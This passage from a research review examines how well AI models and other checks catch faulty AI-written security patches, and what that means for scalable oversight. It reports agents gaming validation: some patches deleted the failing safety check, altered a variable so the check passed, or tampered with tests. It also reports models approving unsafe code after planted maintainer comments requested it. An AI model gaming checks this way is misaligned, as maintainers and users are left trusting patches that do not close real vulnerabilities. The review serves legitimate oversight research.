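OpenAI's researchers argue that checking code can take less work than writing it. But Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in a passage Wheeler quotes, write that for complex vulnerabilities, a person often needs at least as much understanding to be confident in a patch as to write a good one. If that also applies to models, a model that misunderstood a flaw when it wrote a patch will often misunderstand it when it reviews the patch.

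A made-up example shows how much it could matter if a reviewer shares the agent's errors. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 41 are faulty, about the failure rate of the best agent on PatchBench. One reviewer accepts all 59 good patches and misses 30% of the faulty ones, so it accepts 12 faulty patches. Of the 71 patches it accepts, 83% are sound. A second reviewer also accepts all the good patches, but it shares the agent's misreading of many of the flaws and misses 70% of the faulty patches. It accepts 29 faulty patches, so only 67% of the 88 it accepts are sound.

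| Reviewers (hypothetical) | Faulty patches accepted | Share of accepted patches that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 59% |
| One that misses 70% of faulty patches | 29 | 67% |
| One that misses 30% | 12 | 83% |
| Two that each miss 30%, independently | 4 | 94% |

The two reviewers in the bottom row do well only because their mistakes are independent. If they always missed the same patches, the second reviewer would catch none of the 12 that the first let through.

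The example also unrealistically assumes that reviewers never reject a good patch. In *Scaling security reviews at 1Password*, Barker (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the reactions the company's security staff left on its AI reviewer's findings were thumbs-down. The true share of bad findings could be lower, because staff may react more often to findings that annoy them, but false alarms clearly take up their time.

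### What a new conversation changes

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's judgment of its own code depends on where the code appears in a conversation. The researchers had models write patches for issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real Python bugs, and rate each patch for correctness. Each project's tests showed which patches worked. In some trials, the model rated the patch in a new conversation, where the user's message included the patch. In others, the model rated it in the same reply as the patch or in its next reply.

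The researchers measured how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when the model rated its patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so in the next reply, and 0.89 when it did so in the same reply as the patch. Most of the drop came from the failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of the working ones.

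The models did not seem to be reacting to the idea of authorship. When Khullar and colleagues put the patch in a new conversation and told the model that it had written the code, the average rating typically moved by less than half a point out of ten. When they placed another model's patch in the conversation as if the reviewer had written it, the score stayed at 0.99. The large effect therefore appeared only when a model reviewed its own patch in its own conversation. A developer who tested a reviewer on other models' patches would miss the problem.

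A second experiment was closer to security review. The researchers added code comments that appeared to come from a maintainer and asked for something unsafe, such as a database query open to SQL injection. They kept only the patches that followed these comments, then asked models whether to approve them. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as their own. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently help.

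This is good evidence for moving a review into a new conversation, which takes little effort, but weaker evidence that doing so is enough. With a near-perfect score of 0.99, most of the failing patches must have been easy to recognise. A patch that stops a proof of concept (PoC) but leaves the root cause in place is probably harder to judge. The experiments also used models no newer than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and each patch was a single attempt, without the long record of tests and edits that a working agent builds up.

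Some bias may remain even in a new conversation. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own writing and linked this ability to a preference for it. According to Khullar and colleagues, Wataoka and colleagues later traced the preference to familiarity: a model gives higher scores to text that it finds predictable, and it finds its own text predictable in any conversation.

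This kind of self-preference is a problem mainly when a model chooses between several answers, and it is not always a mistake, because a strong model's own answer may be the best one. But Khullar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that self-preference leads to bad judgments disproportionately often when the model's own answer is wrong, which is when a patch most needs critical review.

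### Song's comparison of reviewers

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared review in the same conversation, review by the same model in a new conversation, and review by models from other developers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song then had Claude insert five errors into each, 150 in all, such as a wrong fact, an inconsistency or a missing feature.

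Claude reviewed the work under four conditions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash each reviewed it under two, with and without the request Claude had originally received. Each of the ten conditions had three runs over the 30 pieces, for a total of 900 review sessions. A program compared the reviewers' reports with the list of planted errors.

The table gives averages for seven of the conditions. F1 combines the other two measures into one score that is high only if both are high.

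| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with the original request | 38.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4, without it | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without it | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new conversation | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the original request | 20.0% | 35.1% | 24.0% |
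| Claude Opus 4.6, second review in the same conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Claude's reviews in a new conversation were not significantly better than its reviews in the same one. The reviews in a new conversation found slightly fewer errors but also raised fewer false alarms. After correction for the number of comparisons, only a second review in the same conversation differed significantly from a review in a new one, and it was worse.

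GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead over Claude in a new conversation could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than Claude did when reviewing its own work, so a reviewer from another developer is not always better. On the Python programs alone, Claude in a new conversation had the best F1, 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the planted errors in the code (40.0% against 36.7%), but its F1 was lower because it raised more false alarms. A project worried about missed vulnerabilities might still prefer GPT-5.4.

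### Two reviews from one model or from two

A second model helped more clearly when Song combined reviews. In the first run, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews, each in a new conversation, found 64 (42.7%). The difference of 14 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006), but its likely range is wide, from about 7 to 22 points.

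GPT-5.4 may have improved the results because it notices different errors from Claude, or because it is a better reviewer. In the first run, GPT-5.4 alone found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude reviews together. On the 29 pieces of work for which Song had complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that is not statistically significant. Song accepts that the experiment does not separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable one.

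The overlap between reviews somewhat supports the idea that the models notice different things. On average, two Claude reviews had in common about 52% of all the errors that either one found. For Claude and GPT-5.4 it was 46%, and for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 37%. But a reviewer that finds few errors will have a low overlap with any other reviewer, so these percentages are weak evidence at best.

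The two models also tended to miss the same errors. In the first run, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their successes had been unrelated, together they should have found about 96, but they found 85. Similar training could explain part of that shortfall, as could some errors being hard for any reviewer to find.

### How far Song's results apply to patches

None of Song's 150 errors was a faulty security patch, and 100 of them were in tutorials and presentation scripts. An agent that writes a shallow patch has usually misread the flaw, but Claude inserted these errors on request, so a fresh Claude reviewer had no misreading to repeat. The experiment therefore leaves out the situation in the made-up example in which the reviewer misses 70% of the faulty patches, and it may understate the value of using a different model as the reviewer.

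The measurements are also uncertain because results vary widely between runs. Claude's three runs in a new conversation found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the 56.7% comes from the best of them. Across all combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors and the Claude pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%. The mixed pairs always found more, but these combinations reuse the same few runs.

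Song, who worked alone, excluded one run of Claude's same-conversation reviews because 92% of its descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files, which made it impossible to confirm that they were unedited model output. Song has no raw output to check the other Claude reviews against. Song also excluded 14 sessions in which another model crashed, ran out of time or returned something unreadable.

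Language may also have affected the score. All the work was in Korean, but in the first run Claude wrote 20 of its 30 fresh reviews in English. The matching program looked for Korean keywords, so it may have missed some errors that Claude described in English.

### Do different models miss different flaws?

Larger studies of correlated errors come from outside code review. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. According to Song's summary, when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about a third if they had picked randomly among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

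*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that a model acting as a judge tends to favour models whose mistakes resemble its own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. If the same is true of security patches, a second model will catch fewer of the first model's mistakes than its overall accuracy suggests, and the problem could grow as models get better. But a multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, one of which is often more tempting than the rest, while a patch reviewer can fail in many more ways, such as never opening the file that contains the second route to the flaw.

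More direct evidence on security comes from Airbnb. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested three models on vulnerabilities from the company's own code. Outside researchers, hired testers or Airbnb's engineers had found each one, and the company had since fixed it. In one task, the models reviewed the 40 code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. In the other, they searched the code as it stood just before each of 49 fixes. The models had no hint about what the flaw was or whether there was one.

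| Model | Found when reviewing the change | Found when searching the existing code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18% | 37% |

With so few cases, only the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on code changes is statistically reliable. The records of what each model did are more informative. In three cases, a program loaded data with an unsafe YAML function, a well-known mistake that can let an attacker run code. GPT-5.5 opened the file containing the mistake each time but reported nothing, while Sonnet consistently found this mistake.

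Sonnet had different weaknesses. When it noticed suspicious code, it sometimes found a permission check on a similar function nearby and stopped without confirming that the check covered the suspicious code. In another case, both models read code that let anyone trigger a privileged operation for any user. GPT-5.5 recognised the attack, while Sonnet described the code as unconventional. A reviewer with these weaknesses might well accept a patch that blocks one path to a flaw but leaves another open.

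In the security evidence, these examples are the best reason to expect two models to catch more vulnerabilities than one model would. But Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri do not report how many vulnerabilities each pair of models found together, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They also did not select code that the models had written, and they tested whether models could find flaws, not whether they could judge repairs. GPT-5.5 decided whether each model's findings, including its own, matched the known vulnerability. Any bias in its own favour did not keep Sonnet from ranking first on existing code.

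The setup of the task may have mattered as much as the choice of model. The researchers told the models reviewing a change to look only for newly introduced flaws, and to miss a theoretical problem rather than raise a false alarm. When the models missed a vulnerability in this task, they usually reported nothing. Opus 4.7 opened no files in 12 of the 40 reviews. Most of those 12 were of very small changes, such as a new value for one parameter. Security patches can be just as small, and the correct repair in mruby changed only one number.

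Opus and Sonnet also provide a little evidence about reviewers from the same family. In the search of existing code, Sonnet used its tools about 46 times per case on average and Opus about 16 times, and Sonnet found nearly twice as many vulnerabilities. Two models from one developer can evidently differ greatly as reviewers. But Khullar and colleagues cite Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025), who found that models acting as judges favour output from related models as well as their own. Neither result shows how often a model would accept faulty patches written by another model in its family.

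### Models as judges of security patches

The most useful measure would be the false-acceptance rate, the share of faulty patches that a reviewer accepts, but studies of models that judge security patches mostly report other measures. For PatchEval, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 judge AI-written patches. Their verdicts matched the results of running the PoC and tests in 76% to 81% of cases.

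An agreement rate counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together. If only a fifth of the patches were good, a judge that rejected every patch would agree with the tests 80% of the time and never accept a bad one. Another judge with the same agreement rate could accept many bad patches. Wei and colleagues report that the judges sometimes rejected a working patch because it was written differently from the official fix. This suggests that the judges partly compared the text of the two patches instead of working out what the new code did.

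A judge can also catch faults that tests miss. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a test on 1,000 AI-written patches for 50 bugs that sanitizers had found. The judge had a rubric for each bug, listing the requirements for a good fix. It rejected 219 (43.5%) of the 504 patches that stopped the bug from recurring. About a quarter of the rejections cited a failure to address the root cause, and 5.5% cited a new problem introduced by the patch.

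That rejection rate is close to the 39% of Codex's PoC-stopping patches that failed stricter checks on PatchBench, but the patches and standards differed, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Some of the rejections were mistakes. In five of them, part of the judge's stated reason was that the code would not compile, although all five patches had already compiled and run. The 219 rejections also don't show how many of the 285 accepted patches were faulty.

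Models are much more reliable when they only have to recognise a known answer. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a model decided whether a reported flaw matched the evidence for a known vulnerability. It agreed with two security specialists on 48 of 50 reports. The researchers also checked every match it accepted in the whole evaluation and found only one that was wrong. A reviewer of a patch for a newly discovered vulnerability has no known answer to compare it with.

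### How the 1Password models graded themselves

The 1Password study is one of the few in which models graded their own security patches. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each graded every patch, and the model that had written the patch graded it in a new conversation with a separate prompt. Mierczuk and colleagues report that the two models differed systematically in how they graded their own work. To compensate, the researchers averaged each patch's two grades with equal weight.

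One model may grade everything more strictly, so a difference between the models does not prove that either favoured itself. But it does mean that comparing them by their self-assessments would have been unfair to one of them. It also means that when one assistant both writes and reviews patches, the reliability of its approval can depend on which assistant it is.

Averaging reduces the influence of one lenient grader, but it can't correct a mistake that both make. The researchers also sent cases to human reviewers when the two models disagreed, but a shared mistake wouldn't trigger that review. This may have happened with the Copy Fail patches. According to flyingpenguin's figures, the graders overlooked the off-by-one error in about nine in ten of the patches that contained it, whichever model had written them.

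The faulty reference fix that both models worked from is a more likely explanation for this failure than the graders' training. Two reviewers from different developers can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same wrong information, such as an answer key, a bug report or the author's account of the cause.

The grades matched the researchers' own review 66% of the time, a lower rate than on PatchEval. The task may have been harder, because 1Password sorted patches into five outcomes, which also covered side effects and new vulnerabilities.

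More reviewers don't necessarily help either. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a vulnerability search in which more than 80 agents, including some whose only job was to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL's code for encrypted messages had a flaw. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker learn something about a secret message from how the program handled altered copies of it. The researchers then ran a single test and found that the flaw did not exist.

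## Which checks do not rest on a model's judgment?

The result of a test depends on what the program does, not on how plausible the code looks. But somebody still has to choose the inputs and decide what the right result is. The published checks differ mainly in where the inputs and expected results come from, which also determines whether anyone can use a check on a newly found flaw.

### More attacks on the same flaw

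The simplest check is to run the proof-of-concept attack before and after the patch. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a third run with the patch removed. If the attack works, then fails, then works again, the patch almost certainly stopped it, rather than a broken build. All 23 patches in the trial passed, including 11 for an independent project. A patch that only adds a guard at the crash site would also pass, and the paper claims only that the patches block the demonstrated attack.

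*ContraFix* (2026) requires a patch to build, to stop the original PoC and every available variant that causes the same crash, and to pass the regression tests. The variants help catch a patch that recognises only one input. They are less useful for detecting a patch that adds a guard at the crash site, because they all lead to the same crash and one guard may stop them all.

A stricter check is to search for attacks that get past the patch. plexus-utils, a Java library that can unpack archives, shows why this matters. In 2016 its developers fixed a flaw that let a malicious archive write files outside the target folder. The new code compared the file's path with the folder's path as plain text, so it still allowed writes to a neighbouring folder whose name began with the same characters. The fix stopped the reported attack, but the developers did not close this gap until 2025.

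*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) uses this example to introduce a system in which one agent attacks and another repairs. The attacking agent writes a proof of concept (PoC) for the reported flaw, and the repairing agent edits the program until the PoC fails. The attacking agent then tries to exploit the same flaw in the patched program. This continues for up to four rounds, and the final patch must stop every attack that succeeded along the way. It must also pass all the project's tests that passed before.

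A separate program, rather than either agent, checks whether an attack works by running it. The program records that the attack succeeded, that the software blocked it, or that the run was inconclusive, for example because the build failed. An inconclusive run counts for neither agent. The program also undoes any changes that the repairing agent makes to the PoCs or that the attacking agent makes to the software.

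Such precautions matter because the software that runs a test can spoil the result. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of early repair tools, from before language models wrote patches. In the audit's PHP tasks, the patched PHP interpreter was used to help determine whether it passed its own tests.

### What the extra attacks achieved

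Iranmanesh and colleagues tested P2Patch on 101 known vulnerabilities, 60 in Java and 41 in C and C++, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In 41 runs (41%), the attacking agent found another working attack after the patch had stopped the first. A system that checked only the original proof-of-concept attack would have accepted all 41 patches. The program did not check whether each new attack differed in substance from earlier ones, so the researchers treat 41% as an upper limit. With three other models, the figure ranged from 31% to 47%.

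They then ran human-written attacks that neither agent had seen. The project's official fix stops some of these attacks, but for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities the researchers found attacks that still work against it. The table gives the average share of attacks that the patches stopped, counting a vulnerability with no accepted patch as zero.

| Method | Attacks that the official fix stops | Attacks that the official fix misses |
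|---|---|---|
| One repair, no PoC | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| Repair checked with one PoC | 80.9% | 47.1% |
| Repair checked with one PoC and further attacks | 84.7% | 62.5% |

The gain from the first PoC could be due to chance. The gain from the further attacks probably isn't (p = 0.002 and p = 0.016), and adding them never lowered a score. But on attacks that the official fix stops, the full system scored the same as the single repair for 81 of the 101 vulnerabilities. The full system cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for the single repair.

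In one case, having a proof of concept (PoC) made the patch worse. The agent with the PoC repaired only the route that the PoC used, while the agent without one repaired several. The attacking agent then found no way around the narrower patch, so nothing prompted a wider repair. A successful attack proves that a patch is incomplete, regardless of any model's judgment. The method's main weakness is that a failed search may only mean that the attacking agent missed something.

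### Fuzzing and comparing outputs

A fuzzer can search for further attacks without relying on a model's understanding of the flaw. Two ten-minute runs per vulnerability were enough to expose many bad patches on PatchBench. But the sanitizer used with it detects only memory errors and similar faults, so it would miss an archive written to the wrong folder or a database query that an attacker had altered.

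Even for memory errors, a short fuzzing run is weak evidence that a patch is correct. In Meta's trial, 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick, a model from early 2025, passed ten minutes of fuzzing, but security experts rejected 39 of them. A current model would probably produce fewer bad patches, but fuzzing would be no better at detecting them.

Comparing the patched program with a correctly repaired one caught 32 of the 39 bad patches in Meta's trial and rejected none of the five good ones. Gaps in the method partly explain the seven misses. For some vulnerabilities, the PoC never reached the point in the repaired program where Meta's tool makes its comparison. If the analysis of both programs ran out of time, the tool counted them as matching.

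Two good patches can behave differently, so Wu and colleagues recommend having a reviewer assess any difference in behavior that the program's requirements don't settle.

### What maintainers' tests add

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of maintainers' tests for security patches. It covers 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects, including PHP, Python and the V8 JavaScript engine. The maintainers had added a new test with each fix. The researchers ran three repair systems (PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-agent) with both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, making five attempts per vulnerability with each combination.

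Of 6,270 attempts, 2,952 produced a patch that stopped the proof-of-concept exploit and passed the existing tests, but 1,250 of those patches (42.3%) failed the maintainers' tests. The failure rate ranged from 32% for SWE-agent to 50% for San2Patch, both using Claude Sonnet 4. The models tested are now old, but Le and colleagues found a similar problem with the newer Claude Opus 4.7.

More attempts would not have helped with many of the vulnerabilities. For 28% of them, the systems produced patches that passed the basic checks, but none passed the maintainers' test. For 31%, every patch that passed the basic checks also passed the maintainers' test. Yu and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the vulnerability than on the repair system.

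The researchers compared the 1,250 rejected patches with the maintainers' fixes. In 54%, the agent had edited the right place but violated the program's specification, as in the PHP `range()` patch. In 41%, it had edited a different function from the one the maintainers changed, which the researchers took as a sign that it had misunderstood the cause. This rule is rather strict, since a flaw can sometimes be fixed well in more than one function.

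The other 4% had poor code. One patch to LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, added two numbers and then checked whether the sum was too large to store. The C++ standard does not define what happens when it is, so a compiler may assume the sum always fits and delete the check. The finished program might then lack a safeguard that a person reading the patch would see.

Some bad patches also passed the maintainers' tests. Yu and colleagues read the 1,702 patches that passed and judged 74% of them equivalent to the maintainers' fix. Another 16% worked but were slower or harder to understand. The remaining 172 (10%) got around a safety check instead of repairing the flaw. Some reserved far more memory than the program needed, so a wrong index would still land inside it. Others deleted the check that had failed, or changed a variable just before the check to make it pass.

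The researchers report that collecting these tests also took substantial manual work, because each old project had its own dependencies and test system.

### Proving a property

All these checks try a limited number of inputs. Formal verification instead proves that a program has a stated property for every input. For Heartbleed, the property might be that no heartbeat request can make OpenSSL read past the end of the request.

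But a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. A version of OpenSSL that never answered a heartbeat would satisfy the Heartbleed property, even though its heartbeat feature would not work. The property can also be wrong. In plexus-utils, one could have proved that every accepted path began with the same characters as the target folder's path, but an archive could still have written to a neighbouring folder whose path began with those characters.

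*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a system that tries to deal with the first problem. A formal verifier guides a model's repairs until the program passes. The system's developers also measured the number of independent routes through the code to check that a repair had not drastically changed the program. This might expose a patch that deletes a whole feature, but two programs with the same number of routes can do different things.

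The main difficulty is writing the property to be verified. According to *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026), existing tools usually require a rigid formal language for this, and memory safety is hard to verify when it depends on several functions. The paper proposes having a language model reason about memory safety in ordinary language instead, but the result then depends on the model's judgment again.

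### No reference for a new flaw

The strictest checks in the benchmarks depend on a human fix, which a newly found flaw does not yet have. Even maintainers' tests depend on one. Yu and colleagues say that a developer usually creates these tests by running the PoC on the correctly repaired program and recording what it does as the expected result. Several projects, including PHP and LLVM, have scripts for this.

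| Check | Source of the right answer | Usable on a new flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Original PoC | Whether the attack works | Yes, if there is a PoC |
| Further attacks | Whether the attack works | Yes, if a model, fuzzer or person can find them |
| Fuzzing with a sanitizer | General rules about memory use | Yes, for memory errors |
| Comparison with the vulnerable program | The program's old behaviour | Yes, but a good fix may have to change it |
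| Comparison with a repaired program | A human fix | No |
| Maintainers' new tests | A human fix | No |
| Formal proof | A written property | Only if somebody can state the property |

Yu and colleagues say their method is suited mainly to evaluating repair systems, not to checking patches as an agent writes them, because it needs a correct patch to produce the tests. They leave producing tests without one to future work. Running the same scripts on an agent's patched program would not solve this problem, because the scripts would record whatever the patch does as correct.

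P2Patch avoids part of the problem because its attacks need no human fix, but the researchers still sorted the attacks used for scoring with help from the official fixes. To check the program's normal behaviour, P2Patch relies on the project's existing tests, which Le and colleagues showed can miss a regression.

A human fix is also an imperfect reference. Iranmanesh and colleagues found gaps in the official fixes for 40 of their 101 vulnerabilities. They call these candidate gaps because their own team identified them. Projects later closed 14 of the gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the first fix. If a patch closed such a gap, a strict comparison with the official fix could count the improvement as an error.

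### When the agent writes the tests

An agent can write its own tests. Running them doesn't require judgment, but the agent must use judgment to choose the expected results. Wu and colleagues warn that a generated test may cover new behaviour but be based on the same misreading that produced the bad patch.

They also report that, in ordinary bug repair, 50 of 229 patches (22%) that had passed generated tests failed tests held back from the repair process. In another set of such patches, 58 of 176 (33%) failed. Generated tests therefore let many faulty patches through, but these figures don't measure how often a shared misreading was the reason.

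The order in which agents write fixes and tests is another reason for caution. A test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards can at least detect the problem. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 5,439 patches for ordinary Python bugs in which the agent had also edited tests. In 52% of them, the agent wrote all of its tests after finishing the necessary fix. Only 8.7% had a record of a test failing before the fix and passing after it.

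The same study shows that agents' tests have some value. The researchers inserted 1,962 small faults into repaired programs, and the agents' tests caught 102 (23%) of the faults that the benchmark's own tests had missed.

Asking for more tests doesn't seem to produce better patches. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 runs on 500 ordinary Python bugs. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the bugs and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

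Models differ in many ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four models, encouraging or discouraging new test files. The agents changed their behaviour as asked on 37% to 93% of the bugs, depending on the model. The number of bugs solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant. The agents could still run existing tests, so this does not show that testing is useless.

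The files' contents may explain part of the result. Agents wrote more print statements than assertions, which fail automatically if a condition is false. A print statement only shows a value, which the agent that wrote the patch then has to interpret.

Tests can also leave out parts of the real software. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) analysed 1.2 million commits from 2025 and found that coding agents were more likely than other authors to add mocks, which are simple stand-ins for parts of a program. Mocks are often useful, but a test that replaces the vulnerable part with a mock can't show whether an attacker can still exploit the real part.

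Some repair systems try to separate the tests from the patch. In *EviRepair* (2026), agents first agree on a diagnosis and turn it into a list of checks. The system then runs every check on the patched program. A reviewing agent sees the results but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote the patch, so it can't be swayed by a persuasive explanation. But the system does not revise the diagnosis at this stage, so if the diagnosis is wrong, the checks may confirm the wrong repair.

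A model's judgment can also decide the outcome after a test has failed. *Multi-Agent End-to-End Vulnerability Management for Mitigating Recurring Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a system that reruns the original vulnerability detector on the patched code. If the detector still reports the flaw, an agent decides whether the report is a false alarm. Detectors do raise false alarms, but the agent can also dismiss a correct warning.

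### Advice from Anthropic and OpenSSF

In 1Password's post, Anthropic advises checking patches by running them and keeping experts as the final reviewers. It bases this advice on its observation that verifying and patching flaws is now the bottleneck. That is a reason to improve verification, but it isn't evidence that the recommended method works.

The P2Patch experiment provides some evidence for keeping expert reviewers. Two people reviewed every patch that had passed the automatic checks, looking for changed behaviour, weakened security code and tampering with tests. They rejected one of 99 patches by Claude Haiku 4.5 but 26 of 92 by GPT-5.6 Luna. How much human review adds may therefore depend heavily on which model wrote the patch. The reviewers did not see the results of the hidden attacks, so they could have been wrong about some patches.

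CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, gives simpler advice to people who report flaws. They should have their agents write and run a complete proof of concept (PoC), and test that any proposed fix resolves the issue. This would spare maintainers some false reports and useless patches. But nearly all of the best agents' patches already pass a test against the original PoC, so that test alone would reject few of them.

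Wheeler's OpenSSF guide tells developers not to presume that AI can correctly fix every vulnerability. It bases this on PatchBench and on 1Password's study, though it notes Trail of Bits' objections to the study. PatchBench is the stronger evidence because it covers far more vulnerabilities and doesn't rely on models to grade the patches. The guide limits its warning to the models of 2026, and says that AI can be especially good at repairs confined to a few neighbouring lines once somebody has identified the problem.

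Both recommendations depend on expert time. Wang and colleagues describe expert review as usually reliable but too slow for the number of vulnerabilities waiting. 1Password paid an average of $2.11 per attempt with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8, including the agent's own validation. Those prices exclude the work of confirming that a patch closes the flaw and preserves the program's behaviour. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, quoted by Wheeler, warn that people who audit AI patches for complex flaws may spend most of their time reading code they end up rejecting.

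## What does this show about scalable oversight?

The hope behind scalable oversight is that people can supervise AI work without redoing it. Applied to security patches, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Checking a patch is easier than writing it.
2. A model that checks a patch adds information that the patch's author lacked.
3. So a person who relies on the checking model can accept good patches and refuse bad ones without repeating the work.

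Oversight saves no effort if checking a fix takes as much work as writing it, and the checker's approval adds little assurance if the checker knows only what the author knew.

### Is a patch easier to check than to write?

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that using AI to help with oversight assumes the help is simpler to judge than the original work. Their example is a bug in code, which is easier to verify than to find. One of their test tasks, 3-SAT, shows the difference. It gives a list of three-part conditions and asks for true-or-false values that make at least one part of every condition true. Finding such values can take a long search, but one condition with three false parts is enough to show that an answer is wrong.

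A PoC has the same advantage. It runs in seconds, and if the attack still works, the patch has failed, however convincing its explanation. But Mierczuk and colleagues stress, in the passage that Wheeler quotes, that being confident in a patch for a complex flaw can take as much understanding as writing one.

Both can be right, because a reviewer can reject a patch after finding one bad input, but to approve it they have to believe that none remains. In 3-SAT, approval is easy too, because the reviewer can check a solution against a list of conditions. A vulnerable program has no such list. To approve a repair in mruby, a reviewer has to know the rule that the compiler and the virtual machine both follow for where arguments go. Learning that rule is nearly all the work of the repair, since the code change is a single number.

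The easiest check, rerunning the original PoC, also catches few failures. On PatchBench, it exposed only 6 of the 87 failures by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because the agent could run the PoC too. An overseer who reruns it mostly repeats a check the agent has already made.

Human review is slow and unreliable. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review short pieces of code written by ChatGPT. The contractors could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece, but they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than the models did. In METR's study, maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written reference changes, so METR adjusted its results for AI-written changes.

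To find out how often Mierczuk and colleagues are right, researchers would have to time programmers on both jobs, using the same flaws. Saunders and colleagues accept that their assumption has exceptions. For example, judging a plan for dealing with climate change may require answering hard economic questions, which may themselves depend on the effects of climate change. Patch review can be circular in a similar way, because the author of a shallow patch got the root cause wrong, and a reviewer can't safely approve a patch without identifying the root cause correctly.

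### What a checker knows that the author did not

A checker can add information even if it is the same model as the author, provided it does something the author did not do. P2Patch is the clearest case, because its attacking agent often got past patches written by the same model. The two agents had the same training and presumably many of the same weaknesses, but each successful attack still provided new information about the program.

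New material doesn't always add new information. Le and colleagues tested agents on 25 C and C++ bugs with and without the PoC, usually a raw input file. In both conditions, 92% of patches stopped the attack and 36% passed the maintainers' tests. The agents already had a crash report showing where the program failed, and they could learn little more from an unreadable file. In Go, where the PoC was a short, readable program, agents stopped the attack much more often when they had it.

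A fresh conversation adds no information and only removes the author's notes. Starting one helped greatly in the experiment by Khullar and colleagues but made no significant difference in Song's.

Research on self-correction also suggests that outside information helps models more than reconsidering their answers does. McAleese and colleagues report that models have corrected their own answers more successfully when they got additional information than when they only reconsidered. Song cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which reconsidering without outside feedback made answers less accurate. Song also describes an earlier pilot in which several reviewing stages could see each other's conclusions, and the later stages only agreed with the earlier ones.

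In the 1Password study, having the right information mattered more than the checker's ability. According to flyingpenguin, the model graders missed off-by-one errors in the Copy Fail patches. The researchers found them without a model grader, by comparing the structure of each rewritten function with the corrected Linux code. This worked because the researchers had the right answer, which was missing from the models' answer key and which nobody has for a new flaw.

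### Critics that help people

In much of the research on oversight, the overseer is a person helped by a model. *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (Bowman et al., 2022) tested such teams on exam and reading-comprehension questions. McAleese and colleagues report that the teams answered more accurately than people or the model alone. Accuracy is easy to measure on multiple-choice questions, but answering them is very different from reviewing code.

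Saunders and colleagues chose a more open task, finding faults in summaries. People found about 50% more faults when they could see a model's criticisms. With the criticisms, they also found the intended faults 50% more often in summaries that people had written to be misleading.

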